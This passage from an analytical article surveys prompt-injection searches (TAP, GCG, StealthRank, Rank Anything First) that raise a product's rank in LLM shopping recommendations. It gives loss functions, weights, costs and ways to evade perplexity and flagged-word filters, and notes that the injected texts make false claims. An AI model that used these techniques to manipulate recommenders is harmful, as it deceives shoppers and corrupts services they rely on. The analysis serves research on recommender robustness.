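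They also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.3 for the recommender model and 1.0 for the attacker model. The higher setting makes three texts written from the same record more likely to differ. The lower one keeps the recommender model's answers fairly stable, so the order of the products remains an important source of variation.

This example shows one round with invented figures. The search is working on two texts, A and B, and b and w are both set to 2 to keep the tree small.

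| New text | Written from | Scores in two answers | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 3 and 5 | 4.0 | deleted |
| A2 | A | 8 and 2 | 5.0 | deleted |
| B1 | B | 7 and 6 | 6.5 | kept |
| B2 | B | 5 and 6 | 5.5 | kept |

No text averages above 7, so the search continues from B1 and B2. It drops all of A's descendants, even though A2 put the product first in one answer. In the next round, the attacker model receives B1's results, which were second and third place, and writes a revision that scores 8 and 7. The revision's average of 7.5 is above 7, so the program returns it.

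### Why a rank needs no judge

The original method needs a model to judge whether an answer fulfils a harmful request, because people can disagree about that. A short program can extract a product's place in a list, so Pfrommer and colleagues dropped the judge and used the ranking score directly. *StruQ* (2024), a paper on defending against prompt injection, also dropped the judge. Its version of TAP looked for text that would make a model give a particular response, so it could simply check the output for that string.

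A judge's quality rating can misdirect a search for higher rank. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, kept a judge model in their search. The judge extracted the promoted entity's rank and rated quality from 1 to 10. They defined success by rank alone, because a claim about an entity's ranking could raise the quality rating without moving the entity up the list.

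The ranking search doesn't need off-topic pruning because the shopper's question stays the same, and the injected text can affect only how the model responds to it. In a jailbreak search, the attacker model writes the whole request, so it can drift towards a harmless question that the target answers without giving the attacker anything useful. In the ranking search, an irrelevant text will probably get a low score and drop out in step 3, and if it does raise the product's rank, it has achieved the seller's goal.

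In step 2 of the original method, the judge discards weak candidates before they use any queries. The ranking version loses this advantage, so every text the attacker model writes requires m answers from the recommender model. The score measures only rank, so it doesn't fall when a text makes false claims or would look odd to a shopper, and the attacker model's instructions explicitly allowed deception.

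### What the search achieved in 2024

For each of the 50 categories in their dataset, Pfrommer and colleagues promoted the product with the lowest average ranking score. This makes the test hard in one respect, because the recommender model was least likely to favour that product, but it also leaves the most room for improvement. They ran a separate search for each category and each recommender model. They published the results in the proceedings of a November 2024 conference.

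| Recommender model | Mean gain in points | Mean normalised gain | Approximate score before | Approximate score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.13 | 76% | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% | 1.7 | 7.7 |

The last two columns are estimates. Dividing the mean gain by the mean normalised gain gives roughly the average largest possible gain, and subtracting that from 8 gives the starting score. This would be exact only if every promoted product had started from the same score. By these estimates, a typical promoted product rose from near the bottom of the list to about second place with GPT-4 Turbo, and almost always to first with Llama 3 70B. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it ended between third and fourth place. In every group, some products were harder to promote than others.

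The CHUWI tablet's page ranked poorly under almost any brand name, and GPT-4 Turbo usually placed the tablet in the bottom half of the list. Injecting the text from the search consistently moved it to first place.

The GPT-4 Turbo results are surprising because a page's content had little effect on that model's rankings in the earlier experiment. Injected text that only made the page more persuasive should therefore have had little effect too. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them sensitive to anything that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears in the prompt. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the kind of text their search produced.

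The published examples, all found with GPT-4 Turbo, are fluent English sentences. They praise the product and disparage its rivals, as advertising might, but they also contain open instructions to the recommender model to list the product first, often presented as a service to the shopper. One even specifies the answer's opening sentence, much like the target string in GCG, except that here the recommender model receives the request in plain words. A perplexity filter, which detects improbable text, would be unlikely to flag such sentences, but a shopper who saw them on a product page would find them strange.

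The attacker model's instructions suggested commanding the recommender model directly, and their worked examples did so too. The search may have succeeded with commands because it mostly tried them, so the directive style of its results doesn't prove that commands work best. Testing whether another style works as well requires running the search with different instructions, which a later group did.

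### Two answers make a noisy test

A text's average over two answers is only an estimate of its expected score. When a search tests many texts and takes the one with the best estimate, it tends to choose a text whose estimate is too high by chance. Suppose an injected text scores 8 in half of all answers and 5 in the other half. Its true average is 6.5, below the threshold of 7. But with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, both answers score 8, and the text passes with a recorded average 1.5 points above its true one.

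A chance of one in four may seem tolerable, but a full round tests 15 texts. If all 15 have this distribution and their scores are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.75¹⁵ ≈ 0.987

The search would therefore stop in that round 98.7% of the time, although no text in it deserved to pass.

Using more answers per text helps less than one might expect if the stopping rule stays the same. The next table shows the same calculation for larger values of m.

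| Answers per text (m) | Scores of 8 needed to average above 7 | Chance that one text passes | Chance that at least one of 15 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 3 | 31% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 94% |
| 50 | 34 | 0.8% | 11% |

Averaging four answers instead of two makes a false pass slightly more likely, because three scores of 8 and one of 5 are enough to pass, with an average of 7.25. Even with ten answers, the search would almost certainly stop too early, because the text's true average is only half a point below the threshold and telling the two apart reliably takes dozens of answers. But the recorded average does become more accurate. A text that only just passes with ten answers has a recorded average of 7.1, which overstates its true average by 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 points with two answers.

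Noise can also keep the search from finding a better text already in the tree. If one of the 15 texts always scores 8 and the other 14 score 8 or 5 with equal probability, the reliable text always passes, but on average 3.5 of the others do too. If the program returns one of the passing texts at random, it returns the reliable one only about 26% of the time. Noise can also remove a good text at the pruning step. A text that puts the product first in nine answers out of ten and last in the other has a true average of 7.3. There is a 19% chance that at least one of its two answers is the bad one, which would lower its recorded average to 4.5 or less, and the program would probably delete it.

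How much this matters depends on the recommender model. If a product is near the bottom of nearly every list, coming first in 2% of answers and second in another 2%, a text with no effect has a 0.12% chance of passing the two-answer test. The chance that at least one of 69 such texts passes is about 8%, so luck alone couldn't explain many successful searches on a product like this.

If a model simply copied the order of the products in the prompt, however, the product's score would depend only on where the shuffling put it. A useless text would pass if the product came first in one prompt and first or second in the other, which happens in 3 of the 64 equally likely combinations. Over 69 texts, the chance of at least one pass would be 96%. Mixtral didn't rank by position alone, but position accounted for most of the variation in its rankings, so luck must have affected its searches much more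 than those on the other models.

Testing all candidates in the same two orders would make the comparison fairer, since no text could win by drawing a better position. But it would also bring back the problem Kumar and Lakkaraju had with GCG, whose first texts suited one order and failed in others. It would be safer to treat the two-answer test as a preliminary round and then test each passing text on a set of new answers. The text with a true average of 6.5 should average about 6.5 in the second test, however lucky it was in the first, and the program could resume the search if the result was too low.

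### Do the gains hold up on fresh answers?

Noisy selection can make the search return a weaker text than it could have found, which lowers the real gain. It can also inflate the reported gain, but only if researchers score the final text using the same answers that led the search to choose it. Scoring the text on new answers would remove this bias.

Pfrommer and colleagues estimated the scores before manipulation from ten runs per category. They don't state how many answers they used to estimate the scores after manipulation, or whether they generated those answers after the search had ended. Their charts show a whole distribution of scores for some manipulated products, which suggests that they collected more than the two answers the search used. The Mixtral result is weak evidence for the same conclusion. If its searches often stopped because of a favourable order, the answers that stopped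 them would average at least 7.5, but the estimated score after manipulation is about 6.7. That figure could also mean that many Mixtral searches never passed the test.

The choice of product adds a smaller bias that fresh answers after the search wouldn't remove. The researchers picked the product with the lowest average over ten runs, and some of those products probably scored low partly by chance. If a model had no preference among eight products, each would have a true average of 4.5, but the lowest of the eight averages over ten shuffled runs would typically be about 3.4. A text with no effect would then appear to gain 1.1 points when the product was measured again. The bias is much smaller for a product like the CHUWI tablet, which did badly in most runs. It is again likely to be largest for Mixtral, because a product's ten-run average with that model depended heavily on its positions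 in the shuffled lists.

*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later measured how often a success in the search holds up, using a ranking version of TAP with the same number of roots, branching factor, width, depth and answers per text. The recommender model, Llama-3.1-8B, always chose the most probable next token, so only the order of the products varied between answers. The search stopped when the recommender ranked the promoted product first in both random orders. This happened for 61% of the products when Llama-3.1-8B was also the attacker model, and for 51% when the attacker was the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

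Nimase and colleagues then ranked each product in ten new orders and took its median rank. Of the products that had reached first place in the search, 78% had a median rank of 1 with one attacker model and 77% with the other. This standard is fairly lenient, because a product can meet it by coming first in only six of the ten orders.

Caville and colleagues found a similar rate in a search that accepted a text as soon as a single answer put the promoted entity first. When they retried the successful texts in fresh sessions, 80.5% of attempts reproduced the result on average. They kept the sources in the same order, so this retest covers only the randomness in the model's output. The texts might have done worse if the order had also changed.

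Both results are much better than the worst case in the calculation above, where a lucky text would usually stop the search, so most of the texts that passed were evidently good. If Pfrommer and colleagues reused the answers from their search, their reported gains are probably too high, but the gains would still be large after a loss of the size seen in 2026.

### Tree searches on rankings since 2024

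Three later studies used TAP or a closely related method to promote products or businesses, and their results vary with the models, the instructions to the attacker model and the items promoted. In 2025, Tang and colleagues ran the 2024 version as a baseline for their own method, using open models with around 7 billion parameters. They report that these models struggled with the long prompts and often gave output in the wrong format, so they repeated runs until they got a valid one. TAP depends on correctly formatted output more than GCG does, because the program has to extract a new text from each of the attacker model's replies and a ranking from each of the recommender model's answers.

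The problem comes partly from how much the prompts require of the attacker model. Pfrommer and colleagues required it to return its reasoning and its new text in a structured format. Nimase and colleagues asked for the text alone, and their search worked with an 8-billion-parameter attacker model. The average gain was practically the same with a 14-billion-parameter model.

They also gave the attacker model a different task. It had to write natural product copy of at most 60 words, with no instructions to the recommender model, and it was told which products the copy was competing against. The resulting texts read like advertising, with specific benefits and favourable comparisons to rivals. The search still promoted products after this change of style, which the 2024 experiment had not included.

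The sizes of the gains should be compared with care because *GEO-Bench* uses a different measure. It divides a product's improvement in rank by n − 1, the number of places between last and first, instead of by the number of places the product could rise. It also promotes every product in each list in turn, including the one that already ranks first and can't rise. On average, a product can rise only half of the n − 1 places, so the highest possible average score is about 0.5.

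TAP's average over five datasets was 0.179, a little over a third of that maximum. On the dataset derived from the product pages that Pfrommer and colleagues collected, it was 0.32, or nearly two thirds. This is towards the lower end of the 2024 normalised gains, which ran from 58% to 96%. The banned commands may explain part of the gap, but the benchmark also used shorter descriptions, a smaller recommender model and products from all parts of the list. On three catalogues of ten products released with Kumar and Lakkaraju's work, the average was only 0.05, and the search didn't move any product into first place. TAP's result on one set of products therefore doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

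Nimase and colleagues conclude that TAP is effective because of feedback from the recommender model. When they asked the same attacker model for one text and used it untested, the average gain was 0.053, less than a third of TAP's. But in TAP, the attacker model revises its texts after seeing how they performed, and the program also chooses the best of several dozen. A fairer test of revision would compare TAP with the best of an equal number of texts written independently. If the two did equally well, a seller could skip the tree and try many texts. The jailbreak experiments suggest that the number of different attempts matters a lot, since TAP lost nearly half of its successes without branching.

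Caville and colleagues returned to a single chain of revisions, adapting PAIR to recommendations by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They retrieved live web pages, had the attacker model edit one that already mentioned the entity to be promoted, and gave the edited page back to Claude with the other sources unchanged. That page could be a business's own site, as in the earlier studies, or someone else's article. The program applied each attempt's edits to the original page, so changes didn't accumulate.

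Each search used one of 23 editing techniques and stopped after 20 attempts if it hadn't succeeded. The entity reached first place in 62 of 124 searches, but these covered only eight combinations of query and model, so they are far from 124 independent tests. Because each search kept to one technique, Caville and colleagues could compare styles of text, which is harder when a search can use any technique. Text stating that the entity ranked highly, and ready-made lists with it at the top, generally worked better than instructions to the model, although the size of the difference depended on which Claude model they tested.

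## Adding readability to gradient-based search

TAP writes ordinary sentences, but GCG produces jumbled text that a shopper would notice on a product page and a perplexity filter would flag. Two later methods, StealthRank and Rank Anything First, still use gradients to search but add terms that favour text resembling natural language.

### Why GCG produces gibberish

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) points out that GCG's objective does not reward fluency or grammar. Without that reward, the search is very unlikely to find fluent text by chance. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. If 50 tokens could plausibly come next at each point in a normal sentence, about 10³⁴ of those texts are fluent, or one in 10⁵⁶.

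Fluent texts are a small share of all possible texts, but there are still far too many to try them all, and some may promote a product well. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) offers some evidence that readable text can work. It compares gradient-guided swaps with swaps suggested by a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. The masked language model's swaps produced much more readable texts that still manipulated the target models.

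To measure readability, researchers mostly use perplexity, which they compute from the probability that a language model gives each token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Suppose a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their product is 0.001 and their geometric mean is 0.1, so the perplexity is 1/0.1 = 10. Swapping the last token for one with a probability of 0.00002 raises the perplexity to 100.

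### StealthRank: three goals in one loss

Tang and colleagues designed StealthRank to minimise a weighted sum, which they call an energy:

E = λ₁·E_rank + λ₂·E_fluency + λ₃·E_words

E_rank is the loss that Kumar and Lakkaraju used with GCG. E_fluency is low when the text consists mostly of tokens to which the recommender model assigns high probability at each position. E_words penalises overlap with a list of overt ranking and promotional terms. The published formula for E_words has a minus sign that would reward those terms, but this is probably a misprint, because including E_words made them much rarer. After trying various combinations, Tang and colleagues set the weights to 50, 1 and 5. These weights don't show how much each goal matters, because the three losses are on different scales.

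StealthRank doesn't swap tokens. For each position in the text, it stores a score for every token in the vocabulary, so a text of 30 tokens has 960,000 scores if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. A standard function called softmax turns the scores at each position into proportions that add up to 1. The text is then a blend of tokens at every position, and the program can adjust the blend gradually. Each step changes all the scores at once:

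new scores = old scores − η × gradient of E + random noise

The step size η is 0.03. The noise helps the search leave a poor solution that no small change would improve. Its standard deviation shrinks in stages from 0.1 to 0.001 over the 2,000 steps so that the text can settle. StealthRank takes this procedure, known as Langevin dynamics, from an earlier method for controlling what a language model writes.

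The search also starts from fluent text. The program prompts the recommender model with the product's description and a sentence asking for help getting the product to the top of the list, then takes the first set of scores from the model's continuation. Tang and colleagues found that this produced better texts in the early steps than starting from random scores.

### What the conversion to words loses

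A seller can't publish a blend of tokens, so the program picks the highest-scoring token for each position. GCG uses blends only for its estimates and then tests real tokens, but StealthRank optimises the blend itself, so the published text can behave quite differently from the blend.

In an invented example, one position holds 40% "quiet", 35% "compact" and 25% "durable". The blend has a ranking loss of 1.0, but the loss would be 3.0 with "quiet" alone, 2.2 with "compact" and 2.6 with "durable". The program writes "quiet" because it has the largest share, even though it has the highest loss of the three. Readability can suffer in a similar way. If the scores at two neighboring positions are split between "hot milk" and "cold brew", with "hot" slightly ahead at the first position and "brew" at the second, the program writes "hot brew".

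Xing, Li and colleagues, who introduced Rank Anything First in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, found that this conversion often substantially damaged both rank and readability. The blend's loss kept falling during a StealthRank run, but the best texts frequently came from early steps. In one run, a book ranked seventh with the starting text, first after about 300 steps and ninth after about 1,000. In another, a coffee machine ranked first with the starting text, but had dropped to seventh after about 200 steps and was apparently missing from the list after about 1,000. Xing, Li and colleagues chose these runs to illustrate their point and were proposing a competing method, although their paper shares an author, Xiyang Hu, with the StealthRank paper.

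StealthRank's failures support the same explanation. Tang and colleagues give two cases in which the text changed by only one token, or slightly more, between evaluations, and the product went from first place to not being mentioned. A small change in the scores can put a different token ahead at some position, so the product's rank can jump up and down while the loss falls smoothly. Other runs got stuck on repetitive or malformed text.

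A partial remedy, used by Tang and colleagues, is to convert the scores to words regularly during the run, test the product's rank and keep the best text. This saves good texts that later steps would spoil, but it can also select a text that ranked well by chance, as TAP's two-answer test can.

### Which StealthRank terms mattered

An ablation removes or reweights parts of a method to find out what each contributes. Tang and colleagues ran one on coffee machines with Llama-3.1-8B. The flagged-word rate in the table covers only texts produced after step 1,000 that put the product first.

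| Version | Mean rank | Perplexity | Flagged-word rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 1.2 | 71.9 | 6.5% |
| Ranking term only | 1.6 | 60.4 | 61.6% |
| High weight on forbidden words | 1.8 | 115.2 | 15.2% |
| High weight on fluency, no forbidden-word term | 1.1 | 59.3 | 87.7% |

The differences in rank are too small to support a conclusion. The published standard deviations suggest that each row covers ten trials. If so, the product came first eight times and second twice with all three terms, and first nine times and second once with the high fluency weight, so the best two versions differ by one place in one trial.

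The forbidden-word term worked, since most of the successful texts produced without it contained flagged words. But the version that gave the term a high weight had a higher flagged-word rate than the full method and the least readable text. Avoiding the obvious words for getting a high rank may push the search towards stranger wording.

There is little sign that the fluency term made the text more readable. The most direct comparison is between the two versions without a forbidden-word term, which had almost the same perplexity, 60.4 with the ranking term alone and 59.3 with a high weight on fluency. Much of StealthRank's readability may therefore come from the model-written starting text, which Tang and colleagues don't report varying in this experiment. That text might also explain some of the flagged words, because the model wrote it in response to a request about ranking.

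### Rank Anything First: one token at a time

Rank Anything First avoids the conversion problem by working with real tokens throughout. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. The method adapts an earlier jailbreak search, and it writes the injected text from left to right, as a language model does. For each new position, the program does the following:

1. Put a random token in the position.
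2. Shortlist 512 tokens by adding two scores, a gradient estimate of each token's effect on the ranking loss and the log-probability of that token coming next.
3. Compute the exact ranking loss and readability loss for each shortlisted token, combine them, and draw a token at random, with a higher chance for tokens that have a lower combined loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the best candidate stays the same or the combined loss stops changing. Then fix the token and move to the next position.

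The readability loss of a token x is −log p(x | description, text so far). Because the program writes from left to right, one forward pass gives this loss for every possible next token, and only the ranking loss needs a gradient estimate. If the program swapped a token in the middle of a text, as GCG does, the probabilities of all the later tokens would change, and it would have to recompute them for each swap.

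The combined loss is

L(x) = w_rank·L_rank(x) + w_read·L_read(x)

where w_rank is fixed at 40. Xing and colleagues found that with a fixed w_read as well, the search favoured either rank or readability throughout the text. They therefore made w_read depend on how sure the model is of the next token:

w_read = β·(H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of the model's prediction, −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens. It is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability and reaches its maximum, H_max, when every token is equally likely. With β = 2, the weight lies between 0 and 2. After "stainless", a model may give "steel" almost all the probability, and any other word would look odd. At the start of a new sentence, many words would look normal, so the search can choose one that helps the product.

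The next table works this out for an invented vocabulary of four tokens, where H_max = log 4 = 1.39.

| | Model is confident | Model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the four tokens | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Entropy H | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Readability weight w_read | 1.76 | 0.15 |
| Readability loss, likeliest token | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Readability loss, least likely token | 4.61 | 2.30 |
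| Drop in ranking loss that offsets the difference | 0.20 | 0.005 |

When the model is confident, the least likely token's readability penalty is 1.76 × (4.61 − 0.03) = 8.0 higher than the most likely token's. Since the ranking loss has a weight of 40, the token must lower that loss by 8.0 / 40 = 0.20 to make up for it. The ranking loss is an average over the target string's tokens, so a five-token target must become about 2.7 times as likely. When the model is unsure, an increase of about 3% in the target's probability is enough.

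The weight varies less with a real vocabulary. Llama-3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so H_max is 11.8. w_read is 1.2 if the model divides its prediction evenly among 100 tokens, and 1.9 if it divides it between two. For the weight to be near 0, the model would have to spread its prediction almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. Unlikely tokens also tend to have a larger readability loss when the model is confident, so even a fixed weight would penalize them more in that case. Xing and colleagues' ablation doesn't include a version with fixed weights, so the contribution of the entropy formula is unknown.

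### Why readability improved the rank

The ablation of Rank Anything First covers books, cameras and coffee machines, with Llama-3.1-8B as the recommender model and ten products in random order.

| Goals in the search | Mean rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and readability | 3.69 | 14.1 |
| Ranking only | 5.01 | 75.1 |
| Readability only | 5.81 | 13.1 |

Xing and colleagues put the rank without injected text at 5.5, the average position on a list of ten, but they didn't measure it for the products they promoted. The readability-only version is a better baseline because it also lengthens the description. Its mean rank of 5.81 suggests that extra text doesn't help by itself. Compared with that baseline, the full method gained 2.1 places and the ranking-only version gained 0.8.

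These perplexities can't be compared with StealthRank's in the previous table because Xing and colleagues measured the product description and injected text together, while Tang and colleagues measured the injected text alone. Including a normal description lowers the perplexity. In a direct comparison, however, human readers found the text from Rank Anything First more natural than StealthRank's.

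The readability goal improved the rank, which is surprising because a perfect search that considered only the ranking loss would get that loss at least as low as a search that also had to keep the text readable. Either the ranking-only search missed good texts, or it found texts with a low loss that didn't rank well when the products were shuffled.

Xing and colleagues favour the first possibility. They observed that without the readability goal, the shortlist changed substantially from one repetition to the next. The best candidate therefore rarely stayed the same, which made it hard to settle on a token and multiplied the running time. With the readability goal, the same plausible words keep appearing on the shortlist, so the program can compare them properly.

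The ablation is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Xing and colleagues report ranks and perplexities, but not the final ranking loss. A higher loss in the ranking-only version would show that the search had failed to find good texts, while a lower loss with a worse rank would suggest that the texts fit the search conditions too closely, as Kumar and Lakkaraju's first texts fit one product order. It is also unclear what the ablation removed. Xing and colleagues describe it as a test of the goals in step 3, but their explanation concerns the shortlist, which comes from step 2. If step 2 still included readability, the shortlist must have become unstable indirectly, perhaps because step 3 kept choosing very different tokens and the gradient changed with them. Xing and colleagues also tuned the settings for the full method and don't report retuning them for the reduced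 versions.

Evidence from another task suggests that readability doesn't always help gradient searches. Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG when searching for texts that activate an internal feature of a model, to see whether it would keep the search from getting stuck in gibberish. They tried four weights from 0.3 to 9, and higher weights made the results worse across the whole set of features. Their search swapped tokens in a text of fixed length and had no rule that required a candidate to repeat, so it couldn't benefit from a steadier shortlist in the way Xing and colleagues propose. The benefit may therefore be specific to Xing and colleagues' procedure, or to the task of ranking products.

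Both ablations may also have prompted the model in a format it wasn't trained on. Nimase and colleagues found that the released code for StealthRank and Rank Anything First, which the ablations may have used, formats prompts for Llama-3.1 in the chat template of the older Llama-2. When they corrected the template and tested the texts with a different ranking prompt from the one used in the search, neither method improved rankings much. Adding the texts also multiplied the perplexity of a product's description by 4.32 for StealthRank and 1.56 for Rank Anything First.

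### How readable texts fail

Xing and colleagues describe two ways in which Rank Anything First can fail. In the first, the text reads well but doesn't raise the product's ranking. This happens when the model assigns most of the probability to a few possible next tokens, so the readability weight is high and the search follows the model's prediction. One such text for a camera listed more and more uses for it, but nothing that would make the recommender model rank it higher. Because the program fixes each token before it moves on, it can't replace an early word that led to a bland sentence. A higher ranking weight might prevent this, but it would make the wording stranger.

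The second failure is repetition across products. Searches for different items, such as an espresso machine and a cappuccino maker, produced almost the same stock phrases about materials and ease of use. The phrases helped each product, and each search handled only one product, so the loss had no term that discouraged reusing them. A platform could look for repeated phrases across its listings. A seller who used the method for only one product could still be detected, because other sellers' searches could arrive at the same phrases.

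Readable text can also make false claims. One published sample credits a novel with a major literary prize, and another reports praise from users of a coffee machine. The readability loss rewards claims that are common in product descriptions, whether or not they are true. A fluent sentence about a prize may mislead the shopper as well as the recommender model, whereas gibberish seldom makes a claim that a shopper could believe.

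## Computing cost, query cost and success compared

GCG and its readable variants run a model on hardware the seller controls, while TAP queries a model. Counting the steps of each search shows how much work it takes, and the counts differ by a factor of thousands. It is harder to compare how well the methods work, because two papers report very different results for GCG and StealthRank on the same products and models.

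### The cost of a GCG run

Each GCG iteration takes one gradient pass (a forward and a backward pass) and then B forward passes to compute the exact losses of the B candidate texts. A run of T iterations takes T gradient passes and T × B candidate evaluations. With Zou and colleagues' settings of T = 500 and B = 512, that is 500 gradient passes and 256,000 evaluations.

Evaluating candidates accounts for nearly all of the computation in Greedy Coordinate Gradient. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a gradient pass, which includes both, takes about as much as three evaluations. An iteration with B = 512 therefore takes about as much as 515 evaluations, of which the gradient accounts for about 0.6%. A seller who wants to reduce the computation has to use fewer iterations or test fewer candidates in each.

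Kumar and Lakkaraju didn't report B for their coffee-machine runs, either in the paper or in the notes for their code. If B was 512, each machine's 2,000 iterations required 1,024,000 evaluations. ColdBrew Master, which reached first place after about 100 iterations, would have needed about 51,200, and QuickBrew Express would have needed up to 512,000.

Those two figures are for products in a fixed order. Kumar and Lakkaraju later drew one random order per iteration, which adds no computation to each iteration, though the search may need more iterations. Averaging every candidate's loss over ten orders would multiply the evaluations by ten, to about 10 million in 2,000 iterations.

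The notes list NVIDIA A100 processors with 80 GB of memory but no running time. If an iteration took nine seconds, 2,000 iterations would take five hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost $10.

### The cost of a TAP run

With Pfrommer and colleagues' settings, a TAP search tests at most 9 + 4 × 15 = 69 texts. Each text requires two answers from the recommender model, for a total of up to 138. The search also calls the attacker model up to 72 times, once for each root and once for each revision. If a text passes in the first round, the search ends after at most 18 answers and 12 attacker-model calls.

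| Search for one product | Gradient passes | Texts tested | Complete answers | Attacker-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Zou and colleagues' settings | 500 | 256,000 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG, coffee machines, if B = 512 | 2,000 | 1,024,000 | 0 | 0 |
| TAP, Pfrommer and colleagues' settings | 0 | up to 69 | up to 138 | up to 72 |

GCG can run without generating any complete answers, though a seller would want some to check the product's rank.

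Pfrommer and colleagues put their main costs at about $450 for OpenAI's models, $50 for models hosted by Together AI and $15 for Perplexity's, or $515 in total at 2024 prices. This covered the whole study, including 200 TAP searches (50 product categories on four recommender models) and the experiments on unmanipulated rankings. Dividing the total by 200 gives less than $2.60 per search. Searches on GPT-4 Turbo probably cost more than the average, but even if those 50 searches had accounted for all $450 spent on OpenAI's models, each would have cost $9.

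Pfrommer and colleagues had so many products to promote that they had to limit the search to two answers per text and a shallow tree. They point out that a large company could spend much more on a few products. Collecting 50 answers for each of the 69 texts would take 3,450 answers, 25 times as many as collecting two for each. Running the search with two answers per text and then checking only the winning text on 50 new answers would take 188 in total.

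### Hardware time and queries

A GCG evaluation and a TAP answer require different amounts of computation. For a GCG evaluation, the model processes an existing text in one pass, which produces one number. For a TAP answer, the model generates up to 1,024 tokens, one after another.

By a rough estimate, GCG processes more than 1,800 times as many tokens as TAP, not counting those of TAP's attacker model. If the coffee-machine prompt has 1,000 tokens, a million GCG evaluations process about a billion. In the TAP experiment, each answer involves about 2,000 tokens for eight pages of at most 1,000 characters, perhaps 1,000 for the instructions, and up to 1,024 for the answer itself, so the 138 answers involve at most about 550,000 tokens. A program can save some of GCG's work by processing the unchanged start of the prompt only once.

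The prices are much closer, at an estimated $10 for GCG and at most $9 for TAP. GCG processes its tokens in large batches on a small model, while TAP uses a large model at a commercial rate. A seller therefore has little reason to choose one method over the other on cost alone.

Access matters more than computing time. A seller running GCG can test a million texts without sending anything to the shopping service, so the operator can't detect the attack until the finished text appears on a page. But more computing time won't give the seller the weights of a closed model. Even if the service uses an open model, the seller needs the rest of the prompt, including the operator's instructions and the rivals' pages, to compute the loss. If the seller guesses these wrongly, the search optimises the text for a prompt that the service never uses.

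TAP can work without seeing the operator's instructions, because the model's answers already reflect them. But whoever runs the model receives every query and can charge for it, log it or limit the number. Unlike a seller on a live service, Pfrommer and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves, so they could change the promoted product's page and shuffle the products before every answer.

A seller who ran TAP directly on a live shopping service would have to publish each text, wait for the service to read the page again and then ask the question. If the service read the page once a day, testing 69 texts one at a time would take more than two months. The $9 estimate is therefore for a search on a simulated shopping service, and the seller would still have to test whether the text works on the real one.

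### GCG, TAP and StealthRank on the same small models

Tang and colleagues ran all three methods on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the catalogues of books, cameras and coffee machines released with Kumar and Lakkaraju's work, with ten products per list, and a selection from RAGDOLL, with eight per list. The table gives the promoted product's mean rank. If its rank were random, the mean would be 5.5 for the catalogues and 4.5 for RAGDOLL.

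| Products | Recommender model | StealthRank | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogues | DeepSeek-7B | 2.10 | 2.10 | 4.50 |
| Catalogues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Catalogues | Mistral-7B | 1.46 | 4.30 | 5.40 |
| Catalogues | Vicuna-7B | 2.50 | 2.40 | 5.80 |
| RAGDOLL | DeepSeek-7B | 2.15 | 2.44 | 3.64 |
| RAGDOLL | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.98 | 2.84 | 5.18 |
| RAGDOLL | Mistral-7B | 1.87 | 2.07 | 4.29 |
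| RAGDOLL | Vicuna-7B | 2.39 | 2.21 | 4.59 |

TAP achieved a better rank than GCG in every comparison except one of the eight, Llama-3.1-8B on the catalogues. GCG's average rank over the four RAGDOLL results is 4.4, almost exactly what chance would give.

Tang and colleagues write that StealthRank ranked products best on every model, but in their own results TAP tied with it on DeepSeek-7B for the catalogues and did slightly better on Vicuna-7B for both sets of products. These differences are too small to mean much. TAP's largest lead over StealthRank is 0.18 places, while the paper's two mean ranks for StealthRank on coffee machines with Llama-3.1-8B differ by 0.6 (1.8 in the detailed results and 1.2 in the ablation).

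TAP's results may also leave out some failures. Tang and colleagues don't report how many TAP runs they had to repeat because of wrongly formatted output. Their averages for the eight tablets are multiples of one eighth for StealthRank and GCG but multiples of one seventh for TAP, which suggests one tablet is missing from TAP's results. The repeated runs also mean that TAP used more computation on these models than its settings imply.

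### A much smaller version of GCG

GCG had a greater handicap. Tang and colleagues tested only 20 candidates per iteration from a shortlist of 7,680 possible swaps (256 replacements at each of 30 positions). With Zou and colleagues' settings, GCG tests 512 candidates per iteration from a shortlist of 5,120. If Tang and colleagues' GCG ran for 2,000 iterations, as StealthRank did, it made 40,000 evaluations, less than a sixth of the 256,000 made with Zou and colleagues' settings.

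If 1% of the shortlisted swaps would lower the loss, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them 82% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a sample of 512. GCG keeps the best candidate even when it is worse than the current text, so with samples of 20 the loss would rise in most iterations and the search could lose earlier progress.

Tang and colleagues used this setting to make the comparison fair, and the two methods do use similar amounts of computation. StealthRank computes gradients for five texts at each of 2,000 steps, or 10,000 gradient passes. Counting each gradient pass as three forward passes, that equals 30,000 forward passes, compared with about 46,000 for the small GCG. This suggests that StealthRank makes better use of limited computation. How GCG would perform with its usual settings remains unknown, and a seller with a few hours of processor time would have no reason to stop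 at 20 candidates.

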